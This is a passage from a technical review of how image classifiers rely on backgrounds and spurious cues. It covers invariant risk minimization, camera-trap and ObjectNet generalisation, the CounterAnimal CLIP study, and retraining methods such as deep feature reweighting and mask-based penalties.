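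Experiments that altered the images support the role of availability. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background, or turning the background grey each made networks more accurate on mismatched images. Background changes also affected a 50-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, although pretraining reduced the problem.

Availability is harder to measure than predictivity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability has no single mathematical definition, and describes several proposals based on how simple a cue is or how easily it can be read from an untrained network. Availability inferred only from a network's overuse of a cue cannot explain that overuse, so experiments that change size or colour directly are more informative. The two properties also affect each other. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured higher availability for a shortcut when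 it correlated more strongly with the true class.

### Learning what stays the same across environments

If the background is useful in training but unreliable elsewhere, a classifier needs some way to tell it apart from the object. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes training on images from several environments, such as different countries. Bottou and Lopez-Paz, who both worked on that paper, had also helped introduce the object and context scores.

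Suppose the background in the earlier example predicts the correct class 98% of the time in one country and 92% in another, for an average of 95%. The best weight for the background is 3.89 in the first country and 2.44 in the second, while the best weight for the shape is 2.20 in both. No classifier that uses the background can therefore be the best one for both countries, but among classifiers that use only the shape, the same one is best in both.

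Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which one final classifier is the best in every training environment at once. The practical version minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w\,\Phi) \right\|^2 \right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's score for an image, $R^e$ is its average loss in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty measures how much the loss would change if all the scores were slightly larger or smaller. A classifier based only on the background, with a weight of 2.94, would improve in the first country if its scores were larger and in the second if they were smaller, so it incurs a penalty in both.

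"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method, IRM, on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
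| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The log-odds rule predicts most of the failure of ordinary training. The shape has log-odds of 1.10, and the colour, which is right 85% of the time on average, has log-odds of 1.73. A classifier that followed the colour would be 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the test.

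Arjovsky and colleagues expect ordinary training to work well if the network can represent a rule that makes no errors in any environment and the training data cover many environments. Human labels of clear photographs may come close to meeting the first condition. Nagarajan and colleagues show that this condition is not enough on its own, since ordinary training can produce a network that uses the background even when the object always predicts the label.

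### How many environments are enough

The main reply was *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020). It proved, in a linear model of the problem, that IRM finds the right classifier only if there are more training environments than environmental features, which are features whose relation to the class varies between environments. Otherwise, the classifier that minimises the IRM objective relies on some of those features.

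Suppose, for example, that grass separates cows from camels by 2 units in the first country and 1 in the second, while cloud separates them by 1 in the first and 2 in the second, with equal and independent noise. Each cue varies between the countries, but their sum separates the classes by 3 in both. The best weight for the sum is the same in both countries, so IRM treats the sum as stable. In a third country where each cue separates the classes by 1, the sum would separate them by only 2, which would show that it isn't stable.

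The coloured digits had only one unstable cue and two training environments. Photographs may have hundreds of unstable cues, but Nagarajan and colleagues note that practical datasets usually have no more than three or four training environments.

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that ignores the environmental features on almost all training images but uses them on images unlike those in training. Its IRM penalty is close to zero, yet its accuracy falls almost to zero when the correlations are reversed. A low penalty therefore does not guarantee robustness, although training might not find such a classifier.

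IRM can also fail for reasons related to availability. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) describes a version of the cow and camel problem in which the animal cues are 100 times smaller than the background cues. A classifier needs very large weights to use the animal cues, so IRM may accept one that uses the background. IRM can make the opposite error too. *DivIL* (2025) found that IRM learned some stable features in the paper's artificial data less effectively than others.

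Comparisons on real data have given invariance methods only modest support. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a large survey, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), suggests that ordinary training may be just as competitive. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that, on medical data, methods designed for new environments improved significantly on ordinary training only when the spurious correlation was extreme. These results may partly reflect the choice of tests, since discarding a correlation helps little if it still holds in the new environment.

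### When context is worth keeping

In the first example, where the shape cue is right 90% of the time, following the background works better only if the background is right in more than 90% of the new photographs. If the background stays 95% reliable in some places and becomes uninformative in others, at least 89% of the photographs must come from the places where it is reliable. For a blurred animal whose shape cue is right only 60% of the time, it is enough for 22% of the photographs to come from those places. Context is therefore most valuable when the object is hard to recognise, and a classifier that always ignores it loses accuracy on those images.

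Discarding a cue because it does not cause the outcome can make predictions less robust. In Zuo and Wang's *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026), an outcome $Y$ is the sum of a hidden cause $C_1$, a visible cause $C_2$ and random noise. Another variable, $X$, is $C_1 - C_2$ plus separate noise. The causes and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. $X$ does not cause $Y$ but carries information about $C_1$. The best prediction from $C_2$ alone has a mean squared error of 2. Using $X$ as well gives the prediction $1.5\,C_2 + 0.5\,X$ and lowers the error to 1.5.

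If the mean of $C_1$ then rises by 2, the error increases to 6 without $X$ but only to 2.5 with it. If a change in the environment instead adds noise to $X$, the error with $X$ grows by a quarter of the noise's variance, and leaving $X$ out is better once that variance exceeds 2. In the earlier example of a small computer mouse, $X$ corresponds to the keyboard next to it, which helps as long as the two still appear together.

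*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a similar trade-off in two vision-language models. As the share of training examples with misleading cues increased, the models became more accurate on images with such cues, including types of cue they had not trained on, but less accurate on ordinary images.

A classifier might avoid this trade-off by adjusting to each new place. Zuo and Wang train a method on several environments to determine from unlabelled data whether to use cues such as $X$. The method can succeed only if the unlabelled data look different when the cue has become unreliable.

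*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* instead uses the stable cue to check the unstable one. In the cow and camel example, if the background is right with probability $q$ in a new place, it agrees with the shape cue, which is right 90% of the time, on a proportion $0.9q + 0.1(1-q)$ of the photographs. If the two cues agree on 14% of the photographs, we can calculate without any labels that $q$ is 5%. The best background weight is then −2.94, and the adjusted classifier is right 95% of the time.

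One simulation had a stable cue that was right 75% of the time and an unstable cue that was right 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training reached 9.9% accuracy, IRM 74.9% and the adaptive method 89.2%. The adaptive method needs enough unlabelled images from the new place and a stable cue whose reliability is known. Its guarantee also requires the cues to be independent given the class, but the method still reached 88.6% in a second simulation where they were not. On Camelyon17, a collection of medical images, it did about as well as the other methods once the researchers had tuned them all properly.

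## Networks tested in places they were not trained on

Photographs of real scenes avoid the holes and pasted edges of edited images, and they can show how much accuracy a network loses in unfamiliar surroundings. But that loss is hard to attribute to the background, because lighting, camera angle and the animals often change from place to place too.

### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, illustrated the problem by running photographs of cows through a commercial image-labelling service. For cows in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For one photograph of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. For another, the label closest to "cow" was "mammal".

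The researchers measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Each camera photographs almost the same background every time, and no photographer chooses the framing. They took 57,868 images from 20 cameras in one region, so that the species stayed largely the same. They trained a convolutional network on images taken on even-numbered days at ten of the cameras, then tested it on images from odd-numbered days at those same cameras and on images from nine new ones.

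| Input | Error at known cameras | Error at new cameras | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 | 2.2 |
| Crop around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 | 2.4 |

Learning these backgrounds helps a network classify its training images because each camera records its own mix of species. If one camera mostly photographs raccoons, its rocks and bushes help predict "raccoon" there but not at other cameras.

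Cropping removes most of the background, and it almost halved the difference in error. But it also enlarges the animal, which makes it easier to recognise at any location. The remaining 11-point difference can't come from distant scenery. It may come from vegetation inside the box, or from differences in lighting and pose. In one error on the crops, the network mistook a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose for a raccoon.

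Training on more images from the same cameras helped only a little. Accuracy on crops from new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the available training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expected a much larger number to narrow the gap.

The change of place affected locating animals less than naming them. The average precision of two detectors, which draw boxes around animals, fell from about 77% to 71%. When the researchers used the most confident detection from each burst of images, the difference almost disappeared.

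### Camera traps today

Many current systems therefore use a detector first and then classify each crop. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites a large comparison in which this improved F1, a measure that combines missed animals and false identifications, by around 25%. It also describes an experiment by Schneider and colleagues on images from Canadian parks, in which the best network's accuracy fell from 95.6% at known locations to 68.7% at new ones.

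Fergus adapted an open model, DeepFaune, to British wildlife and tested it on 20,212 images from a citizen-science project. The adapted model was 88.8% accurate, compared with 56.5% for the latest version of DeepFaune and 59.0% for SpeciesNet, a global model. DeepFaune scored lower mostly because its labels were broader than the test's. For instance, it labels every squirrel "squirrel", whereas the test required "red squirrel" or "grey squirrel". When Fergus scored both models on DeepFaune's broader categories, DeepFaune reached 91.4% and the adapted model stayed at 88.8%. A low score in a new place can therefore result from mismatched labels rather than difficulty with the scene.

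Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model for biology, on 546 camera traps without further training. They gave it a list of the species expected at each camera and cropped images that included some background. Its accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at another 162. They say that predicting which new sites a model will work well at is an open problem.

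Training a model on a site's own images can make it less accurate there. For 20 of the cameras, Jeon and colleagues compared the original model with versions trained on each camera's past images and tested on later ones. Ordinary training lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras, from an average of 75.8% to 53.2%. A method that updated only a small part of the network and compensated for rare species raised the average to 82.2%. The researchers attribute the difficulty to scarce images of some species and to changes over time in the mix of animals and in the background, which can vary with the season.

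*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) draws the same lesson from earlier camera-trap research. It recommends testing a model at sites it was not trained on before relying on it, instead of testing it on randomly withheld images from familiar sites.

### ObjectNet: household objects in unusual positions

Unlike camera traps, *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) controlled where objects were photographed. Thousands of paid workers took pictures of objects in their homes. An app assigned each worker a room, a camera angle and a rotation at random, so a worker might have to photograph a chair on its side in a bathroom. The checked collection contained 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which matched ImageNet classes.

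Six ImageNet-trained networks published between 2012 and 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these 113 classes than on the same classes in ImageNet. Newer networks did better on both collections, but the gap stayed about the same.

To find the cause, Barbu and colleagues ranked the four rooms from best to worst for each class, then averaged over classes. Accuracy was about 15 points higher in the best room than in the worst. The gap was 20 points for rotation and 15 for camera angle.

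This method produces a gap even if the room has no effect. With about 160 images per class, each room has about 40. The ResNet-152 tested had an average accuracy of 29%. If a network had a 29% chance of recognising each image of a class, whatever the room, random variation alone would put its best room about 15 points above its worst. Chance gaps are smaller in classes that the network nearly always gets wrong, but the reported figure is still weak evidence that rooms matter. The overall drop of 40 to 45 points does not have this problem, though it combines the effects of all three changes.

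*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) estimates that cropping images to the object's bounding box recovers at most about 30 points, which leaves a gap of at least 15. Part of that recovery may come from enlarging the object and excluding other objects, so the 30 points are an upper limit on the effect of the background.

CLIP models later closed part of the gap on test sets of this kind, possibly because their huge training collections contain photographs resembling the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) checked this by removing such photographs until the training set was no more similar to the test images than ImageNet is. Accuracy fell by a relative 11% on sketches, 6% on artistic renditions, and less than 6% on ObjectNet. Similar training images therefore explain little of CLIP's improvement on ObjectNet.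 The improvement may come from the variety of the training data, but such variety can reduce errors from unusual rotations as well as unusual backgrounds.

### CounterAnimal: the same animal on two backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a dataset called CounterAnimal to test whether CLIP depends on its own set of backgrounds. It contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. The researchers collected 300 to 800 photographs of each kind, removed unclear ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand with terms such as snow, grass, water and sky.

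They then tested one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million captioned web images from the LAION collection. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. They labelled photos with the highest-accuracy background "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background "hard". The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures in the sky and 41.8% in trees.

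The researchers chose the groups by accuracy, not frequency, although the groups are often described as common and uncommon backgrounds. They checked frequency afterwards by searching a larger LAION collection for each animal and counting backgrounds among the 100 closest images. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals listed, and the hard background was more common for seven, including the arctic fox and the beaver. Many of the counts are tiny, such as one flamingo in water and none in the sky.

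The researchers also made a second version of the dataset, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to choose the backgrounds. The last two columns show the drops in accuracy on the two versions, in percentage points.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop, CLIP chose | Drop, ResNet-50 chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 17.1 |
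| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 12.7 |

On the original dataset, ImageNet models generally lost less accuracy than CLIP models. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet lost 10.0 points, and the CLIP model of the same design lost 16.5. But on backgrounds selected using the ResNet-50, the ImageNet model lost slightly more, 18.4 points against 17.1. Which family appears more robust therefore depends largely on which family was used to select the backgrounds.

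Wang, Lin and colleagues consider this a strength. They wanted to expose cues that CLIP models had learned, so they had to choose the backgrounds with CLIP. They interpret the reversal as a sign that the two families learn different cues from different training data.

The table only partly supports that interpretation. The two models that chose the backgrounds each had a drop 10 to 12 points larger on their own version of the dataset, partly because the selection picked the groups on which they happened to differ most. The three other CLIP models lost about as much on backgrounds chosen by the ResNet-50 as on those chosen by CLIP, and two of them lost slightly more. Many of the difficult groups may therefore be difficult for both families. The reversal comes mainly from ImageNet models, which did much worse on the second version.

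The wording of CLIP's captions also affects the result. The original choice was a single caption, "A photo of" followed by the animal's name. Averaging over 80 captions instead reduced the drop for the model used to choose the backgrounds from 30.2 to 23.5 points. The drop is still large, but part of the original drop came from the caption rather than from the network's image features.

Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered images generally lost less accuracy. Adding more training images did not consistently help. Two models that connect a CLIP image network to a language model also lost accuracy when choosing from a shorter list of 20 possible answers. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 30.1%, and MiniGPT4's from 48.0% to 39.7%. LLaVA's drop in points is smaller than that of many CLIP models, but it started from a lower accuracy and lost a quarter of its correct answers,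 compared with about a sixth for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 on the same task.

### How much of the drop comes from the background

A difference between the easy and hard groups could have causes other than the background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined which image regions supported each of CLIP's predictions. They grouped similar patches, blocked the network from using each group in turn, and measured how much the match between image and label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the most important regions lay mainly outside the animal's outline.

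CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all images in each group. They therefore account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the groups. In most of its errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

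This probably underestimates the role of context, because blocking patches can reveal the effect of surroundings that are present but not of surroundings that are missing. For example, without the snow that usually supports the right answer, a network shown a polar bear on grass may choose a similar animal because of the bear's shape. The regions supporting that wrong answer would lie on the bear, so the method would count the error as a confusion between animals, even though the missing snow contributed to it.

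*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) avoided that problem by isolating the animals from their backgrounds before classifying them. For two large CLIP models, the gap between the groups barely changed, staying at about 10 percentage points for one and 6 for the other. If missing snow or unfamiliar grass had caused the whole gap, removing the backgrounds should have closed it, so the animals in the hard groups must also be harder to recognise for other reasons, at least for those models.

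Other researchers nevertheless use the two groups to test the effect of changing backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, trains on the common group and tests on the uncommon one. The measured effect then includes any difference in the animals' poses or appearance.

### A bird recognised by the water

Networks can also get correct answers from context. Agarwal and colleagues report that in one photograph, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a small bird that feeds in streams, by relying on the surrounding water instead of the bird. The CounterAnimal results fit this explanation, as the CLIP model used to choose the backgrounds recognised 81% of water ouzels on water and 48% on the ground. Water is useful evidence for a bird that lives beside streams, so a network that did not use it could do worse in a survey of rivers.

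A larger CLIP model trained on the same images recognised 94% on water and 90% on the ground. It may have learned to recognise the bird well enough to rely little on the water, as the two-cue calculation would predict. Its accuracy was also higher in both places, so the small gap did not require giving up accuracy on water.

### What changes along with the background

Differences in pose, rather than background, may explain some of the CounterAnimal gaps. A flamingo in the sky has its wings spread and its legs stretched out behind it, while one in the water usually stands upright. *Objaverse* (2022) used computer-generated views of 3D objects and found that unusual orientations alone can greatly reduce CLIP's accuracy. Pose may also explain some gaps in the opposite direction. One CLIP model recognised 76% of beavers in water but 85% of those on grass, perhaps because a swimming beaver shows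 little more than its head.

An animal's appearance can change with the season, as its background does. Arctic foxes have a white coat in winter and a darker one in summer, and ptarmigans, which are also in CounterAnimal, turn white in winter too. The model used to choose the backgrounds recognised 67% of arctic foxes on snow and 26% on grass, but the foxes in those photographs probably differ in colour as well, and removing the background would not remove that difference.

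Camera traps have further confounds. The cameras in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* differed in height and angle, and at night some used infrared light and others a white flash. *WildIng* (2026), which studies the change from African to American camera traps, lists blur, poor lighting, vegetation in front of the animal and animals very close to the lens among the difficulties in the American images. A network may fail at a new camera because it has learned only side views in daylight, even if it ignores the scenery.

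A change in the mix of species can lower a network's accuracy even if it recognises each species as well as before. Suppose it correctly identifies 95% of coyotes and 60% of bobcats everywhere. It will be right 88% of the time at a camera where 80% of the animals are coyotes and the rest are bobcats, but only 67% of the time if those proportions are reversed. The average of the two species' accuracies is 77.5% in both places, which is why Jeon and colleagues used that kind of average. Beery and colleagues found a similar overall mix of species at known and new cameras, so differences in the mix are unlikely to explain most of the accuracy gap they found.

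A new region can also contain species that were absent from training. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) identifies both new species and changed backgrounds as causes of sharp falls in accuracy. A network cannot correctly classify a species that is missing from its list of classes, however well it separates animals from their surroundings.

| Comparison | What may change besides the background |
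|---|---|
| Known and new camera traps | Camera, lighting, distance, angle, mix of species |
| One camera over time | Season, weather, mix of species |
| ImageNet and ObjectNet | Rotation, camera angle, the particular objects photographed |
| Easy and hard groups in CounterAnimal | Pose, behaviour, coat or plumage, distance |

ObjectNet comes closest to varying the background independently, because its collection app assigned rooms and rotations at random. But workers chose which object to photograph and where in the room to put it, and lighting and clutter also differ between rooms. Comparing photos of the same object in several rooms, with the same rotation and camera angle, would separate the effect of the background from most of these other factors, though lighting would still need to be controlled.

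### No direct test of context scores

None of these studies measured whether features with high context scores cause errors in new places. They reported the accuracy of whole networks or traced particular predictions to image regions. *From What to How* (2025) came closer by tracing CLIP's errors to individual internal components, and found more than 220 cases involving ambiguous words, text in images or spurious visual cues. It did not compute context scores for those components or relate them to accuracy in new places.

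Camera traps would suit a test of whether a feature responds to an animal or to its surroundings, because they also record empty scenes. When an animal leaves during a burst, the camera may photograph the same place with and without it a second apart. Comparing the feature's activation on the two frames would measure the animal's effect without blanking out part of the image.

Empty frames could also help predict errors. If the network's final layer is linear, a researcher could compare each feature's average activation on empty frames from known and new cameras, then use the weights to calculate how much each difference shifts the scores towards one species. If features with high context scores produce most of a shift towards "raccoon", and the network often mistakes bobcats for raccoons at the new camera, the context scores would have helped explain the errors. The comparison should use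 cameras of the same type under similar lighting, since switching to infrared can change the features even when the scenery is the same.

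## Retraining networks to rely less on the surroundings

If a classifier fails in new scenes because it relies on the surroundings, retraining it to rely on them less should reduce the failures. Researchers can test the network on the same photographs before and after retraining, so differences between places cannot explain a change in its failure rate. But retraining can also improve a network in other ways, so researchers need to check that its reliance on the surroundings has fallen.

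### Replacing only the final layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They train a network in the ordinary way, discard its final layer and keep the remaining layers fixed. They then fit a new linear layer on a small set of images in which every combination of class and background is equally common. A penalty on large weights pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. To use more of the available images, they repeat the fit on ten balanced subsets and average the weights.

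Deep feature reweighting raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. Sagawa and colleagues' own method, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest error during training, reached 91.4%. Their method trains the whole network and requires background labels for every training image, whereas deep feature reweighting requires them only for the small balanced set.

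The backbone did not change, so every feature kept its object and context scores while the predictions improved. Ordinary training had produced the features needed to recognise the birds, but the final layer gave too much weight to features that respond to the background.

The earlier cow and camel classifier would behave the same way. On a balanced set, the background matches the correct animal only half the time, so its best weight falls to zero and the refitted classifier uses only the shape.

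Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images with a matching background | Birds in real scenes | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never trained on birds against mismatched backgrounds recognised birds on plain grey almost as well as the others did. The class scores for a Waterbirds image were also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. When the two contributions are this separate, a new final layer can reduce the background's contribution without damaging the bird's.

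The same approach worked on ImageNet-9. Using the same ImageNet backbone, Kirichenko and colleagues trained one final layer on ordinary photographs and another on a mixture of ordinary photographs and objects on random backgrounds. The layer trained on the mixture was more accurate on random backgrounds and on backgrounds taken from paintings, which were not in the retraining images. It was slightly less accurate on the original photographs.

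### Where a new final layer is not enough

The Waterbirds network had already learned to recognise many kinds of object from ImageNet. To test whether this pretraining was necessary, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images with an easy cue in the top half and a harder one in the bottom half. When the easy cue always matched the class, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, but a linear classifier fitted to their features recovered the harder cue in two of the three versions of the dataset. It failed in the third, where the harder cue was the difference between cars and trucks. When the easy cue matched the class in 99% or 95% of the images, the linear classifier recovered the harder cue in all three.

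*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports a clearer failure of retraining only the final layer. A ResNet-18 learned to separate cats from dogs in images with four artificial cues, including a coloured patch and a border, each matching the class 95% of the time. Retraining only the final layer, on images with the cues randomised, gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. On a version of Waterbirds with a pretrained ResNet-50, the figures were 95.7% and 98.2%. Retraining the final layer therefore works well when the backbone already has useful features of the object, but it cannot add missing ones.

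*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that high worst-group accuracy also doesn't prove that the new layer ignores the spurious cue. In its experiment on skin lesions, the cue was a patch that appeared in some images. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell significantly. Neither group contains the cue, so the gain on malignant lesions may have come partly from the new layer labelling more lesions malignant.

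If features that respond to the background caused the errors, retraining should reduce the differences between those features' weights for the competing classes. To measure how much of the improvement came from features with high context scores, one could divide the effect of a background swap among the features, as suggested earlier for ImageNet-9, both before and after retraining.

### Training with marked objects

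Other methods change the backbone as well, using a mask that marks the object in each training image. An early large-scale example is *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, which used the human labels described earlier to produce masks for more than a million images. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f_\theta(x + z \odot (1-c)),\, y\big)\right],$$

where $c$ is 1 on the parts that belong to the object, $z$ is random noise, $y$ is the correct class and $\ell$ is the classification loss. The network has to find the right class while noise covers everything outside the object. A second technique penalises the network if small changes to pixels outside the object would change the loss.

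The table shows results for a ResNet-50, averaged over four runs.

| Training | Clean images | Noise outside the object | Noise on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Noise outside the object | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| Penalty on outside pixels | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

Combining the techniques improved accuracy with noisy surroundings by about 12 percentage points without reducing accuracy on clean images. Accuracy with noise on the object fell from 12.1% to 9.0%, which supports a shift towards relying on the object. If the network had only become better at handling noise in general, which was possible because the training and the test used the same kind of noise, this accuracy should have risen too. The test doesn't measure accuracy in new scenes, because the noise was added to the original scenery.

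### Better explanations without better behaviour

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared several ways of using object masks in training. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and added one of three spurious cues: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background that matched the class, or a colour tint over the whole image. The cue matched one of ten classes in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They then tested a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer on images in which the cue was random.

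They tested four additions to the ordinary training loss:

| Objective | What it trains the network to do |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classify the object on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | Give every class the same probability when the object is covered |
| Invariance | Produce explanation maps with little weight outside the object |
| Alignment | Produce explanation maps that match the object's outline |

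The first two objectives change the training images, while those in the last two rows act on explanation maps, which show how strongly the class score would respond to a small change in each pixel.

To measure reliance directly, Dembinsky and colleagues showed the trained networks the object alone and the cue alone. They defined the network's preference for the object as

$$\Phi = A_{\text{object}} - A_{\text{cue}},$$

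the difference between the two accuracies. For example, a network that classifies 70% of the objects and 40% of the cues correctly has a preference of 30 points. The separate accuracies matter too, because a network can increase its preference by getting worse at both. Uncertainty sometimes had this effect, lowering accuracy on the cue and on the object.

Sufficiency changed behaviour most reliably. It raised accuracy with random cues by up to 4.8 points on average, mostly when the cue was a patch or a strongly predictive background. Preference for the object usually rose in the same cases. Sufficiency worked less well for the colour tint, which also covers the object and so remains when the background is removed.

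Invariance and alignment mainly improved the explanations. The share of the maps' total weight on the object rose by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy with random cues rose by at most 1.6 points. Maps computed much like those used in training improved the most. Maps made by covering parts of the image, the method most similar to object and context scores, improved less and less consistently. A network can therefore learn to produce maps that highlight the object without relying much more on it.

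All these gains are somewhat inflated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each objective based on accuracy on the images with random cues. The images are also much simpler than photographs of natural scenes. Still, the comparison is strong evidence against judging a retrained network by its explanation maps alone.

### When every training bird has the matching background

In the hardest version of Waterbirds, every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. A network can fit the labels equally well by classifying the bird or the background, so the labels give ordinary training no basis for favoring the bird. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used the network's features to supply the missing information about which one to classify.

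They placed each of 64 birds on a water background and a land background, giving 128 images. They did not use the birds' class labels. For each bird, they subtracted the features of the land image from those of the water image, then averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1. The resulting direction $v$ describes how the features change when only the background changes from land to water.

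During training, they added a penalty on the dependence of the class score $s$ on that direction. The simplest version is

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle^2\right],$$

where $z$ is the list of features and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in angle brackets measures how fast the class score changes as the features move along $v$. For a linear final layer with weights $w$, it is simply $\langle w, v\rangle$.

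With two features, for example, the direction might be (0.8, 0.6), so moving a bird from land to water raises both. If their weights are 3 and −4, the effects on the class score are 2.4 and −2.4, which cancel. Both features still respond to the background and could have high context scores, but the background does not affect the prediction.

Fel and colleagues trained on 2,066 birds and tested on 256 others, each shown on both backgrounds. When they trained all the weights of DINOv2, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, and different versions of the penalty at the final layer raised it to between 93% and 97.7%. The test birds and scenes were the same each time, so this is strong evidence that dependence on the background had caused most of the errors.

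The 128 paired images were essential because they contained the mismatched birds that the training set lacked. The direction also had to describe how the features changed between paired images. With the backbone fixed, the average difference gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for a direction chosen to detect the background as accurately as possible.

When the backbone could change but the penalised direction stayed fixed, the network sometimes began to represent the background along another direction, which the penalty did not affect. Fel and colleagues therefore recalculated the direction from the paired images, usually every 100 training steps. In one experiment, recalculating it every 50 steps was frequent enough to track the change, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%.

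With the penalty above, the background remained easy to detect from the features, but the final layer largely stopped using it. Another version multiplies the dependence by $\langle z, v\rangle$, the size of the features along the background direction. The network can reduce that penalty by making the features stop responding to the background, and it did. Both penalties made predictions more robust, but context scores would probably stay high after training with the first and fall after training with the second.

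Fel and colleagues also applied the method to chest X-rays. In their training set, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no other patient did. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Some versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result, even when an AI agent chose the features to suppress without drain labels. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points.

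### More than one cue

Most photographs contain several possible cues, and removing one can make a classifier worse on some images. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) created the UrbanCars dataset, described earlier, to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, both match the type of car in 90.25% of the training images and both conflict with it in only 0.25%. The researchers measured separately how much accuracy falls when the background, the object or both are misleading, because worst-group accuracy can hide a loss in another group.

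Li and colleagues found that many methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious cues narrowed one of these gaps while widening another. They also found an unexpected cue in ImageNet, a Chinese watermark on many training photographs of cartons. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

Alavi later showed that a gap can widen even if the network's reliance on the remaining cue does not increase. Suppose a linear model adds up log-odds, as in the cow and camel example, and the car contributes 2.5, the background 3 and the second object 1. The table shows how far the correct class leads when the car is clear.

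| Background | Second object | Lead using all cues | Lead without the object cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.5 | −0.5 |
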